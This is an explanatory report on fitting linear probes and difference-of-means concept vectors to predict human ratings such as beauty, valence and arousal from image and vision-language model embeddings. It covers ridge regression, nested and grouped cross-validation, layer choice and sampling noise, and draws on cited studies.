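# Linear probes and concept vectors for human-rated properties in multimodal model embeddings

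## What does it mean to read a human rating from an embedding?

People can rate a photograph for beauty, a face for trustworthiness or a sound for pleasantness. A neural network turns the same photograph or sound into a long list of numbers, and a simple formula applied to those numbers often predicts the average rating. Researchers call the formula a *linear probe* when they fit its weights to the ratings. A *concept vector* serves the same purpose, but researchers build it from groups of examples, usually by subtracting the average of a low-rated group from the average of a high-rated one. Both tools belong to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks.

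Suppose a few dozen people rate each of a thousand photographs for beauty on a scale from 1 to 7, and each photograph gets the mean of its ratings. An image encoder, a network that turns any picture into a list of numbers of fixed length, represents each photograph as 768 numbers. The encoder is frozen, meaning that we don't adjust it to fit the ratings. To score a photograph, we multiply each of its 768 numbers by a weight and add up the results. Can one set of weights rank new photographs in the order people would?

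Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*. They used 900 photographs from OASIS, a public picture set with mean ratings of beauty, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling the picture evokes) and arousal (how calm or intense that feeling is). For each of 180 vision networks, they predicted a photograph's ratings from a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal vector, with the weights fitted to the other photographs. For the 72 networks trained only to recognise objects, and never on ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual beauty ratings averaged 0.746, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none.

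### Embeddings and hidden activations

An *embedding* is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input. In this report, the word usually means an encoder's final output. A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a 768-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, so researchers speak of vectors and directions. A single position in the list rarely has a meaning a person could name.

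A network computes many other vectors before it produces its output. Most current language models and many image encoders are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or small square patches of a picture) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to those vectors. A *hidden activation* is one such vector, at a given layer and token position. A transformer with 24 layers produces 7,200 hidden activations for a 300-token input, so "the model's representation of this photograph" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies a layer and a position. When Conwell and colleagues fitted a separate formula to every layer of their networks, accuracy rose almost steadily with depth for all three ratings.

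### Two kinds of multimodal model

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of input, such as pictures and text. A *dual encoder* has a separate encoder for each kind, and both map their inputs into one shared space. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI trained on pictures with their captions so that each picture and its caption end up close together. SigLIP is a later model of the same type. The match is loose, and pictures and captions still occupy separate regions of the shared space, as Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. This separation matters when a direction found with pictures has to work on text.

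Researchers using a dual encoder most often take its final image vector. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments* (Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues, 2026) did so for 1,544 photographs of rooms, shrines, offices and other built spaces. The version of CLIP used in the study produces 512 numbers per photograph. A weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant accounted for about 87% of the variance in mean valence, and 81% for arousal, on photographs not used in the fitting.

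A *generative vision-language model* passes image representations to a language model, which writes text. LLaVA, an early open model of this kind, joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna. These models can be probed in more places: the output of the image encoder, the vectors that enter the language model, and the activations at every layer and position inside it, including the last position before the model writes its first word. Success at one place does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a probe on the output of LLaVA's image encoder is a probe of CLIP, and the language model may discard the information that the probe uses.

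Researchers can also ask a generative model for a rating directly. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) prompted such models to rate how strongly a picture would affect an average person, using the same numerical scale as the human raters. They sampled 50 answers per picture. The models' valence ratings correlated with the human means at above 0.84, but their arousal ratings correlated at only 0.44 to 0.52, depending on the picture set. A probe instead tests what a researcher can compute from a model's vectors, so the two methods can give different results. A model may write poor ratings even though a probe can predict the human ratings well from its activations, or it may write good ratings using information that no single weighted sum of those activations recovers.

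### Human ratings as targets

A *human-rated property* is one measured by averaging the judgements of human raters. In the survey by Yonekura and colleagues, for example, each participant rated 50 photographs in random order on a seven-point scale. Each rated either valence or arousal, but not both, to keep the two judgements separate. The researchers excluded anyone who gave the same answer for at least 48 of the 50 photographs, which left 4,205 participants for each property and about 120 ratings per photograph. The picture sets that Nowicki and colleagues used have fewer raters, between 39 and 70 per picture, on seven- or nine-point scales.

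The probe then has to predict the mean rating, which doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. Suppose everyone gives one photograph a 4 for beauty, while half the raters give another a 1 and the other half give it a 7. Both photographs have a mean of 4, so the probe's target is the same for both. Real disagreement is less extreme but still large. In the survey of built spaces, the typical standard deviation across raters (roughly how far one rater usually is from the mean) was 0.99 points for valence and 1.24 for arousal. For arousal in OASIS, it was 1.68 points on a seven-point scale.

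The mean rating can be very stable even when people disagree a lot. Conwell and colleagues measured both disagreement and stability on the OASIS photographs. For disagreement, they correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. For stability, they split the raters into two halves and compared the halves' averages, with a standard correction for the smaller groups.

| Rating (OASIS) | One person against the rest | Half the raters against the other half |
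|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.752 | 0.989 |
| Valence | 0.643 | 0.992 |
| Arousal | 0.481 | 0.963 |

So a new group of raters from the same population would produce nearly the same averages, although a typical rater's scores predict those averages only moderately well, and less well for arousal. A probe can therefore predict the average better than most individual raters do, without predicting any one person's ratings particularly well. The discussion of noise ceilings covers how far rater noise limits the best possible score.

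Agreement also depends on the pictures: the one-against-the-rest figure for beauty fell from 0.752 to 0.461 on a second set of 562 images. Agreement probably depends on the population too. Yonekura and colleagues admitted only people whose nationality and longest residence were Japanese, because feelings about a traditional Japanese room may vary with culture. A probe for "beauty" therefore targets the average answer of certain people to a certain question about certain pictures.

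Some labels, such as the number of people in a photograph or the angle of a head, have a physical ground truth. If two annotators disagree about the number of people, a careful recount shows who was wrong. Averaging over more raters gives a more precise mean beauty rating, but there is no physical measurement to check it against. Trustworthiness ratings are the easiest to misread, because a probe that predicts how trustworthy a face looks to raters does not measure how the person behaves.

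Some matters of opinion are easier to read from an embedding than some physical properties. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested both kinds of label with the same procedure on seven image encoders, three of them versions of CLIP. They scored how well a weighted sum reproduced the order of new images (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). The average score was 0.84 for one set of crowd counts and 0.65 for aesthetic ratings of photographs, but only 0.22 for the sideways tilt of a head. How easily a label can be read seems to depend more on what the encoder learned than on whether the label is a matter of opinion. Sonthalia and colleagues hypothesize that variety in the training data explains these differences.

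### Directions and projection scores

A probe or concept vector supplies a list of weights with the same length as an embedding, so the list is also an arrow in the embedding space, called a *direction*. The *dot product* of two lists is the number you get by multiplying them position by position and adding the results. The dot product of an activation with a direction is the *projection score*, which is used as the predicted amount of the property.

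Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the direction for beauty be (0.6, 0, 0.8).

| Photograph | Embedding | Dot product with (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 5, 1) | 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −3, 3) | 0.6 + 0 + 2.4 | 3.0 |
| C | (3, 4, −1) | 1.8 + 0 − 0.8 | 1.0 |

The predicted order is B, A, C. The second number varies most between the photographs but does not affect the scores, because its weight is zero. This direction has length 1, so the score is the length of the embedding's projection onto it, with a minus sign if the projection points the opposite way. Doubling the direction would double every score without changing the order. To turn scores into ratings on the human scale, a probe also needs a scale factor and a constant. For example, halving each score and adding 3 gives B a rating of 4.5, A 4.0 and C 3.5.

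The direction can also be used to change a score. Adding it to photograph A's embedding gives (2.6, 5, 1.8), which scores 3.0, one more than before. Researchers use this to push an activation towards "more beautiful" and test whether the model's output changes accordingly.

A property has *linear accessibility* in a set of activations if a linear function of those activations, a weighted sum plus a constant, predicts it on new items. The test needs new items because a function with 768 weights and a constant can fit any ratings of up to 769 photographs, even random ones, provided the photographs' vectors are affinely independent. A good fit to the photographs used for fitting is therefore little evidence of linear accessibility. Sonthalia and colleagues define a "rank axis" as a direction along which the projections keep a whole set of images in the right order, but they measure how well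 an axis fitted on one group of images orders another. Linear accessibility is a matter of degree, and it is specific to a combination of layer, set of items and group of raters.

Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that most of the operations a network performs on its vectors are linear, so it is convenient to store information that later layers need in linear form. This may be why a weighted sum works. Many interpretability researchers go further and assume the *linear representation hypothesis*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that under this hypothesis, a direction in activation space can represent a concept, so that the projection onto the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, all concepts are best represented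 this way, and an activation is roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its strength. The weak version covers only some concepts.

It remains a hypothesis. The weak version is supported by the success of linear probes on many models and concepts, and by experiments in which adding a single direction changed a model's behaviour in the intended way. Several documented cases in which a model's representation is not a single direction count against the strong version, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. A probe that predicts beauty ratings is evidence only about the part of the hypothesis that concerns reading, not the part that concerns behaviour.

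### Where the two tools came from

The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They froze a trained image classifier and trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer to predict the object in the picture. The probes did not affect the network, and Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error fell at almost every layer and reached 31% at the last one. These probes predicted the same categories that the network had learned, but the paper notes that they could be trained on any other label. Over the next few years, language researchers used the method to look for parts of speech or sentence length in the activations of text models. To read a rating, one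 replaces the classifier with a linear regression.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors a year later in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). A user collects examples of a concept, such as striped textures, and a set of random pictures (some of their experiments used only 30 pictures). A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart by their activations at one layer, and the concept vector is perpendicular to the boundary between them. Kim and colleagues sorted unseen pictures by how closely their activations pointed along such a vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest. They also tested whether the image model's output depended on a concept, for example by computing how the score for "zebra" would change if the activation moved a tiny step along the "striped" vector. They warned that a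 random collection of pictures also yields a vector, so they recomputed each concept's vector, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose effect on the score stayed consistent.

### Prediction, specificity and use

A good score on new photographs supports the claim that a linear function of the embedding predicts the ratings. That may be enough for sorting a photo library by likely appeal.

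Showing that the direction is specific to beauty requires further evidence. If the photographs that people find beautiful are mostly landscapes, a direction that tracks sky and water will rank them well but fail on a set of portraits. Conwell and colleagues cautiously describe what their networks learned as "statistical proxies of affect". To test for specificity, researchers need comparisons in which beauty varies while the properties that usually vary with it stay fixed.

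Showing that the model uses the property requires another kind of evidence. The networks in Conwell and colleagues' main result output object names rather than judgements of beauty, and the researchers compute the weighted sum that predicts beauty separately, in their own analysis. Barez and colleagues define a "feature" as having to both predict a concept and be causally relevant to its expression. Testing for causal relevance means changing the activation along the direction and checking whether the model's output changes to match.

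## How is a linear probe fitted to human ratings?

To fit a linear probe, a researcher needs each photograph's activations and its mean rating. The model stays frozen, so it only has to process each photograph once, and the probe is then fitted by standard regression. Often there are only a few hundred rated photographs, with more activations per photograph than there are photographs, so the probe can memorise the ratings. Most of the effort goes into preventing this and checking whether it has happened.

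### One row per photograph

The final image vector of a dual encoder can serve as the row. A researcher who uses hidden activations instead has to pick a layer and reduce its token vectors to one. One option is to use the vector of the class token, an extra token that many image encoders process alongside the patches to summarize the whole image. Another is *pooling*, which usually means averaging the patch vectors.

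The best choice of encoder and vector depends on the property being rated. *ScoreDial* (Tang, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) compared seven combinations of the two for four kinds of rating. The average patch vector of DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, did best for how slip-resistant a tyre tread looks. CLIP's output did best for the visual complexity of rooms and for how much a picture of food makes people want to eat it. The class token and patch average of DINOv3, joined end to end, did best for the translucency of soap. Papers also differ in which tokens they average. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) leaves out special tokens for some encoders but includes CLIP's class token.

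The researcher then standardises each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The method below penalises large weights, and a dimension with tiny values needs a large weight to have any effect. Without standardising, the penalty would fall hardest on such dimensions merely because of their scale. The researcher should compute the means and standard deviations from the fitting items alone, then use the same numbers to standardise the test items.

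A probe fitted to standardised activations has weights in standardised units. Dividing each weight by its dimension's standard deviation converts the weights to a direction in the original activation space.

### Ridge regression

The usual method is *ridge regression*, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) uses it as a measure of how linearly accessible a task is at each layer. Ridge regression finds the weights that minimise

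‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

- X is the table of standardised activations, with n rows (photographs) and d columns (dimensions).
- y is the list of n mean ratings, each minus the average over the fitting photographs.
- w is the list of d weights.
- ‖ ‖² means "square every entry and add up", so the first term is the total squared error and the second is the total squared weight.
- α is the *penalty*, a number the researcher chooses. At zero, only the errors count. As α grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every prediction moves towards the average rating.

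For any α above zero there is exactly one solution, and it has a formula:

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Xᵀy has one entry per dimension, which measures how that dimension varies with the ratings. XᵀX is a d-by-d table of how the dimensions vary with one another, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse. If no two dimensions were correlated, each weight would be its entry of Xᵀy divided by n + α. When dimensions are correlated, the inverse adjusts the weights so that the information they share isn't counted twice.

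To predict the rating of a new photograph, standardise its activation, take the dot product with w and add back the average rating.

### Why the penalty is needed

When α is zero, a probe with 768 weights and a constant can exactly fit any ratings of 200 photographs, even shuffled ones, provided the photographs' activations are linearly independent. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the ratings equally well, but they give different predictions for new photographs.

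A small example with two photographs and three dimensions shows the problem. Let the activations be (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), with ratings of +1 and −1 relative to the average. The weights (1, −1, 0) and (−1, −2, 1) both reproduce the ratings exactly. For a third photograph at (0, 0, 1), the first set predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, and the two ratings give no reason to prefer either prediction. If we swap the ratings, reversing every sign in either set of weights also gives a perfect fit.

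The penalty breaks such ties in favour of small weights. The squared weights of (1, −1, 0) sum to 2 and those of the alternative sum to 6, so the penalty favours (1, −1, 0). In general, ridge regression keeps a fraction s²/(s² + α) of the unpenalised fit along each main axis of variation in the activations, where s² is the sum of the photographs' squared positions along that axis. With α = 100, an axis with s² = 900 keeps 90% and an axis with s² = 10 keeps 9%. The probe therefore relies on large differences between the photographs and mostly ignores the small ones that it could use to memorise the ratings. This assumes that the rating depends on the large differences. If it depends on a small one, a ridge probe may miss it when there is little data.

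Other measures of how well activations separate two groups have the same weakness. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) calls any pipeline suspect if it reports raw separations without a penalty or held-out estimates when there are more dimensions than items.

Researchers usually choose α by trying a grid of values. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, tried 13 values from 0.001 to 1,000 when they predicted aesthetic ratings from the activations of generative models. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), which predicts brain responses to pictures, uses 20 values from 100 to 100 million. The ranges differ partly because the effect of α depends on its size relative to s², which grows with the number of items, so a value from one study is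 of little use in another. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) chooses α separately for each layer, which is fairer than using one value for all layers when their activations are spread differently.

### Testing on held-out photographs

In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides 200 photographs into five folds of 40, fits the probe on four folds and predicts the ratings in the fifth. This is repeated for each fold, so every photograph's rating is predicted by a probe fitted without it. The score is often R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse.

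The same procedure can choose α if it is run for every value on the grid and the value with the best score is kept. That score is slightly inflated, because it is the highest of several noisy scores. *Nested* cross-validation avoids this by choosing α and testing the probe on different data. An outer loop sets aside one fold at a time. An inner loop runs its own cross-validation on the other four folds to choose α, and a probe fitted on all four with that α then predicts the ratings in the outer fold. With 13 values of α and five folds in both loops, this takes 330 fits, which require little computation because each is calculated directly from a formula.

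The chosen penalty may differ across the five outer folds, so the nested score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, rather than any single probe. Tang and colleagues scored the procedure by repeated nested cross-validation, then used all the ratings to choose an encoder and a penalty, and fitted one final probe for use.

| Rating | Photographs or drawings | Nested R² |
|---|---|---|
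| Tyre tread, slip resistance | 118 | 0.697 |
| Room, visual complexity | 100 | 0.613 |
| Food, desire to eat | 479 | 0.705 |
| Soap, translucency | 150 | 0.909 |

About a hundred rated images can be enough for a useful probe. However, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the soap figure may be too high, because they assigned images to folds without regard to which bar of soap each one showed.

Two photographs of one object have nearly the same activation and rating. If one is in the fitting set and the other in the test set, the probe can score well by memorising, and the test score no longer shows whether it generalises. *Grouped* cross-validation prevents this by keeping all images of one object, room or person, or all excerpts from one recording, in the same fold. Exact duplicates also cause problems. The tyre set contained one image twice, with two conflicting mean ratings, and Tang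 and colleagues dropped both entries.

### What to use as the target

The mean rating is the natural target for ridge regression. It keeps all the differences in rating between photographs, but it treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, and raters may not see those steps as equal.

Some researchers prefer a *median split*: they call the upper half of the photographs "beautiful" and the lower half "not beautiful", and fit a logistic regression. Let tᵢ be +1 or −1 for the two halves, let xᵢ be the activation of photograph i, and let b be a constant. The logistic probe minimises

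Σ log(1 + exp(−tᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + α‖w‖²

Each term is small when the score w·xᵢ + b is far on the correct side of zero. There is no formula for the solution, so a computer finds it step by step. The penalty is needed here as well. With 200 photographs in 768 dimensions, some direction separates the halves perfectly however we assign the photographs to them, so without a penalty the weights would grow without limit.

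A median split discards all the differences within each half. On a seven-point scale with a median of 4, photographs rated 4.1 and 6.9 get the same label, while one rated 3.9 gets the opposite label. If ratings are normally distributed, the split labels correlate with the original ratings at only about 0.80. Labels near the median are also unreliable. In the survey of built spaces by Yonekura and colleagues, each mean valence rating has a standard error of roughly 0.09 points (a standard deviation of 0.99 over about 120 ratings), so a photograph within a tenth of a point of the median could easily have landed in the other half. The median also depends on which photographs are in the set, so adding fifty ugly ones would lower it and change the labels of some others to "beautiful".

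The direction can stay fairly accurate when ratings are split into two classes. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) plotted graded human scores against projections onto a two-class direction for several properties, including word sentiment and the aesthetics of photographs, and found a roughly linear relation each time. A probe fitted to a split can therefore still order photographs within each half, but it needs more data than one fitted to the graded scores, because a two-way label carries at most one bit of information.

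If people compared photographs instead of rating them, the probe can be fitted directly to their choices with a pairwise loss. The probability that a rater prefers photograph i to photograph j is modelled as 1/(1 + exp(−w·(xᵢ − xⱼ))), which is logistic regression on differences of activations. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to full rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of the set, then the best of the remainder, and so on. With simulated annotators built from word-sentiment ratings, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues needed 1,310 single labels to reach 75% accuracy, 468 queries in which the annotator picked and labelled one word out of four, or 191 rankings of four words. But ranking takes people longer per query. At the response times the team measured, labelling would take about 95 minutes in total, picking 51 and ranking 55.

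Two hundred photographs yield 19,900 pairs, but these provide less data than 19,900 independent pairs would, because each photograph appears in 199 of them. The cross-validation folds therefore have to divide the photographs, not the pairs. Ratings on a scale can also be fitted with ordinal regression, which fits one direction plus a set of cut-points between adjacent answers (six for a seven-point scale) and so doesn't assume equal steps between answers.

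The target can also be one person's ratings. Ryu and Yanaka fitted a separate probe for each of 200 people on each of two picture sets, using 100 pictures per person, and compared it with a probe fitted to average ratings of the same pictures. For photographs, using the average hardly changed how well the probe ranked new pictures for that person. In the smallest model, the rank correlation went from 0.604 to 0.596. For artworks, it dropped from 0.568 to 0.418. Average ratings seem to be a decent substitute for a person's own ratings of photographs, but a poor one for artworks. With only ten photographs per person, the personal probes fell to 0.396, below the 0.504 that the same model reached when Ryu and Yanaka asked it for a score.

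### Regression concept vectors

Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors come from a classifier trained on examples with and without a concept, so they are poorly suited to properties that vary by degree. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a regression. Their network labelled small patches of breast tissue as tumour or not. They computed continuous measures of the cell nuclei in up to 300 other patches, such as average area and texture contrast, and used least squares to find the direction in a layer along which each measure increases most. They called each direction a *regression concept vector*. It is a linear probe without a penalty, fitted to a computed measure instead of the human ratings used in this report's examples.

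Graziani and colleagues used R² to check which measures could be predicted linearly from a layer's activations. Most had a high R² from the early layers on. For one shape measure, the Euler coefficient, R² varied widely between reruns and averaged near zero, so they concluded that its vector might be a random direction. They then tested, as Kim and colleagues had, how a small step along each vector would change the network's output, here the tumour score. They summarised the results for each vector by multiplying R² by the mean of these changes divided by their standard deviation, so a badly fitted vector gets a low value even if the tumour score responds to it.

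The regression used the whole flattened activation. In the last block of the network, ResNet-101, that activation is a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, or about 100,000 dimensions. With at most 300 patches to fit that many dimensions, the regression called for a penalty. According to the survey *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022), later work improved the vectors by removing the spatial layout and adding a squared-weight penalty. With those two changes, the method is ridge regression on pooled activations.

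### The EMOIS study from start to finish

Yonekura and colleagues built their picture set, EMOIS (Emotional Impression of Spaces), by searching a commercial image library with keywords for functions (offices, restaurants, vehicle interiors) and atmospheres (derelict, colourful, empty). They left out pictures with people or text so that the ratings would concern the space itself. Because CLIP takes square pictures, they cropped all 1,544 photographs to squares. They showed raters the same crops so that people wouldn't rate parts of a room that the encoder never received.

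Each rater's 50 photographs included six reference photographs that everyone saw, three high and three low on the property being rated. The other 44 came from the rest of the set. The average ratings were very stable, with correlations between random halves of the raters of 0.975 for valence and 0.937 for arousal.

The team had tried to avoid collecting two pictures of the same place. To check for any they had missed, they computed the cosine similarity of CLIP vectors (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) and looked at every pair above 0.9. They found 70 photographs in 33 groups, each showing a single space. They kept these photographs and labelled each group so that all its photographs went into either the fitting set or the test set.

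The probe was a Bayesian ridge regression, which estimates the penalty from the fitting data instead of searching a grid of values. Each of 100 random splits used 80% of the photographs for fitting and the other 20%, about 309, for testing. CLIP's 512 embedding values were standardised using the fitting set. The same splits were used for two encoders trained without captions. The brackets give the range of the middle 95 of the 100 results.

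| Mean R² | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.865 (0.83 to 0.89) | 0.776 (0.73 to 0.82) | 0.707 (0.65 to 0.77) |
| Arousal | 0.807 (0.77 to 0.84) | 0.745 (0.69 to 0.79) | 0.679 (0.63 to 0.72) |

The design required no choice of layer and no hand-tuning of a penalty, which left little room to inflate the score by accident. All 100 splits reuse the same photographs, so the bracketed ranges show how much the score depends on the split, not how it would change with a new collection of rooms. Yonekura and colleagues suggest that CLIP performs best because training on captions brings its vectors closer to human evaluation. That is plausible, but the encoders also differ in their training pictures and in the length of their vectors, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

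The study also examined how the ratings are arranged in the embedding, without using a probe. For each photograph, it averaged the ratings of the five most similar photographs by CLIP vector, excluding pictures of the same space. This average correlated with the photograph's own rating at 0.914 for valence and 0.799 for arousal. Moran's I, which measures how similar neighbours' ratings are (near 0 if they are unrelated, near 1 if they are very similar), was 0.826 for valence and 0.590 for arousal over the ten nearest neighbours. On a two-dimensional map of the embedding, valence changed fairly smoothly from one side to the other, while arousal formed separate patches.

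Squaring the neighbour correlations gives about 0.84 for valence and 0.64 for arousal, which we can roughly compare with the probe's 0.865 and 0.807. For valence, the probe adds little beyond the fact that similar rooms feel similarly pleasant. For arousal it adds a good deal, so a weighted sum can predict arousal even where near neighbours have different ratings. A patchy map of ratings therefore isn't evidence that a linear probe will fail.

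The arrangement depends on the pictures as well as the encoder. In OASIS, the general picture set from the previous section, Moran's I was slightly higher for arousal (0.740) than for valence (0.700). Yonekura and colleagues speculate that the violent, sexual and threatening scenes in OASIS may make its pictures easier to arrange by arousal.

### Layers and tokens in generative models

In a generative vision-language model, the position a probe reads from can matter far more than the regression method. In an extreme case from *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained versions of a small model that produces a few intermediate vectors after reading a picture and before answering a multiple-choice question. In one version, a logistic probe correctly predicted the model's answer letter 69.1% of the time from the hidden activation that produces the answer, but only 32.5% of the time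 from the last intermediate vector. Someone who probed only the intermediate vectors would have concluded that the model barely represents the answer.

The differences are much smaller for aesthetic ratings. Ryu and Yanaka asked two families of models to assess the aesthetics of photographs, and fitted ridge probes at every layer in four places. The figures below are rank correlations with the overall aesthetic score at the best layer for each place.

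| Vector | Qwen3-VL 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder, average | 0.706 | 0.673 |
| Language model, average over image tokens | 0.729 | 0.685 |
| Language model, average over text tokens | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| Language model, last text token | 0.713 | 0.693 |

The text-token rows show that the language model retains information about the aesthetic score. A probe can predict the score from the vectors of the instruction's words, which contain nothing about the photograph until the model's layers move information there. In Gemma 3, ratings of how interesting a photograph's content is became easier to predict from text tokens over the early and middle layers, which is consistent with such a transfer. In Qwen3-VL, text and image tokens predicted these ratings about equally well throughout. The best place to fit a probe also depends on the property and the pictures. Vividness of colour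 was easiest to predict from the image encoder, while Qwen3-VL's image tokens predicted individual taste in artworks better than its text tokens did at every layer.

A probe can be fitted at any of dozens of layers and in several places. Scoring all these options on the test photographs and reporting the highest score tends to overstate how well the probe works. Suppose ten layers are equally good, with a true score of 0.70, and each measured score is off by about 0.05 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.78 on average, and the extra 0.08 is due to chance.

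The inflation is usually smaller with real layers, which share most of their errors because neighbouring layers have similar activations and are tested on the same items. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measures the inflation for 12 layers per model and finds that it adds between 0.001 and 0.019 to accuracy, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares nested cross-validation with a fixed setting and finds no inflation beyond the noise between folds. Both papers use text and compare a modest number of options. The risk of inflation is greater in a study that has 100 rated photographs and also tries several encoders, poolings and prompts.

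The problem is easy to avoid. *Extremely coarse learning objectives* splits the training pictures 80/20, uses the 20% to choose a layer, refits on all the training pictures and predicts the test pictures once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses by cross-validation within the training data, keeping matched pairs of examples in the same fold. Ryu and Yanaka's table reports the best layer's score on the test photographs, so its figures are probably slightly too high. But for their personal probes, they fixed layer 15 in advance for every model.

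The choice of best layer is even less reliable than its score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated nested layer selection over 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was selected 16 times, layer 29 13 times and layer 33 8 times, and the layers next to layer 30 were statistically indistinguishable from it.

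## How is a concept vector computed from group means, and how does it differ from a probe?

The simplest concept vector is the *difference-of-means vector*, which is the average activation for photographs that people rated high for beauty minus the average for those they rated low. It usually points in a different direction from a probe's weights, even when both come from the same photographs and ratings.

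### The difference of means

Write m₁ for the average activation of the high-rated group and m₀ for that of the low-rated group. The vector v, and the version v̂ with length 1, are

v = m₁ − m₀

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

Suppose the high group's mean is m₁ = (3, 1, 4) and the low group's mean is m₀ = (1, 0, 2). Then v = m₁ − m₀ = (2, 1, 2), its length is 3, and v̂ is about (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). The projection scores on v̂ are 5 for the high mean and 2 for the low mean. A new photograph with embedding (2, 2, 1) scores 2.67, which is below the halfway point of 3.5, so a two-way classifier that splits at that point would put it in the low group.

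Dividing each concept vector by its length ensures that a step of a given size moves an activation as far along "beautiful" as along "calm". It also discards the distance between the two averages (3 in this example), which is worth reporting with the spread within each group.

Some researchers subtract the average of all items, instead of the average of the low group, from the average of the high group. If a fraction p of the items have the attribute, this gives (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the items with and without it. This vector points in the same direction as the difference of means but is shorter. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) used this method in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* to compute vectors for the colours and shapes of objects in simple images. They used projection scores to measure how strongly two generative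 models represented each attribute, and found that scores on the shape vectors rose when the prompt told the model to focus on shape.

With ratings, the researcher also has to decide which photographs go into the two groups. A median split uses all of them, while taking only the top and bottom quarters uses half as many but usually gives a larger difference between the group means. The choice of low group matters as much as the choice of high group, because "beautiful minus ugly" and "beautiful minus ordinary" may be different directions. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines each vector by a pair of opposites, such as honesty and deception. The study used text models and 1,036 such pairs, with 1,000 stories written by language models for each side of each pair. Each story is matched with one from the opposite side that has the same setting,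 genre and language, so most differences other than the concept cancel in the subtraction.

Their experiment also shows how many items a vector needs. They computed pairs of vectors for the same concept from separate sets of stories and measured the cosine similarity within each pair. They also tested how well a vector sorted new stories, measured by the probability that a story from one side scores higher than a story from the other (guessing would give 0.5). The ranges below cover the models they tested.

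| Stories per side | Sorting new stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985 to 0.997 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

With eight stories in each group, the concept vector already classifies new stories well, but its direction depends mostly on which stories happened to be chosen. A good classification score is therefore weak evidence that the direction is stable.

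A simple model of sampling noise predicts nearly the same figures. Each computed vector is the true difference plus noise, and the noise in two independent vectors is almost perpendicular when the space has thousands of dimensions. The expected cosine between the two vectors is therefore about 1/(1 + k/n), where n is the number of items per side and k depends on the spread of the items relative to the distance between the group averages. Solving for k from the cosines at n = 8 gives about 9 to 12.5, which predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at n = 128. Photographs rated for beauty differ in many more ways than matched stories do, so k is probably larger for them, and a stable direction probably needs more items.

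### Using the full range of ratings

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use a formula that works for continuous ratings as well as for two groups:

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

Here a is the activation, t is the rating, and cov(a, t) is a list with one covariance per dimension. Each entry of h is the slope of a simple regression that predicts one activation dimension from the rating, so it gives the average change in that dimension when the rating rises by one point. A linear probe instead predicts the rating from all the dimensions at once.

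For two groups, the formula gives the difference of means. Let t be 1 for a fraction p of the photographs and 0 for the rest. Then

cov(a, t) = p·m₁ − p·(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

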